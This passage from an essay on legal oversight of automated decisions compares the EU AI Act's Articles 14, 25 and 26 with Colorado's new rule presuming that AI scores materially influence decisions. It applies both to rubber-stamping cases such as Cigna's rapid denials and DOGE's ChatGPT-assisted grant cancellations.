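Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be built so that people can oversee them, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

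Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly addresses the companies that develop these systems. Article 26 adds that organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The original deadline for most systems listed in the Act was 2 August 2026, but most global companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune's *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026). She complains that nobody says exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

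A more basic weakness is that Article 14 covers what reviewers can do rather than what they actually do. Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign any denial. A system with a clear explanation and a large override button can satisfy much of the article even if the employer allows only two seconds per case. Article 26 comes closer to addressing the causes of rubber-stamping because it requires reviewers to have authority, and a reviewer who risks dismissal for disagreeing hardly has any. But neither article sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch.

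The Act probably wouldn't have covered the humanities grants even if they had been European. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant or revoke "essential public assistance benefits and services", and a grant for an edition of Roman laws is hard to describe that way. If Fox had asked the same kind of question about people's housing benefit in Europe, the Act would have applied. Under Article 25, someone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider. An agency that turned a chatbot into a benefits assessor would therefore have to meet Article 14 itself, even though OpenAI had only built a system for answering questions.

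The Act's requirement that an overseer have both competence and authority would also have exposed the main fault in the review, which was that no grant got the benefit of both. Fox had the authority to save a grant but didn't know the field. McMahon found that McDonald, who did know it, had no authority.

### Colorado's presumption

In the European cases, somebody has to show that a reviewer contributed too little. Colorado reverses the burden of proof. Its attorney general adopted rules for the state's law on automated decisions in November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes them from the point of view of employers. Under Rule 6.2, if a program produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or while deciding, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision. The employer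 can rebut the presumption only with evidence.

Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it by documenting the rest of the review, but can't if the manager simply hires whoever has the highest score.

Staney reports that evidence that a person did more than rubber-stamp an output can include that they independently examined substantial other information and had enough time to do so. The reviewer should also have had the necessary authority and expertise. These conditions correspond closely to the causes of rubber-stamping. NaviHealth's targets and Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would both count as evidence against meaningful review.

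If the presumption stands, a rejected candidate must receive within 30 days an explanation of the program's part in the decision. A candidate who asks for human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45. AI may not assist in that review, so a company cannot use a second model to answer a complaint about the first.

The presumption settles only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney notes that the rules aren't yet final. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

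One kind of evidence the rules accept, that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output, can also be misleading. A careful reviewer may rarely have cause to disagree with a very accurate program, while a careless one can build up a record of disagreement by rejecting a few recommendations at random. Employers could get better evidence by planting some wrong scores among the real ones, as researchers do, and recording how many their reviewers catch.

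Under Colorado's test, the presumption would start against DOGE in the case of the humanities grants, because Fox had a classification of every project in front of him when he drew up the list. He could offer very little to rebut it, since he read no applications, had no expertise and worked through more than a thousand grants in about three weeks. But he also cancelled at least 64 grants that ChatGPT had classified as unconnected to DEI. The rules would let him present those decisions as evidence of independent judgement because they were inconsistent with the output, even though the grant holders did not benefit.
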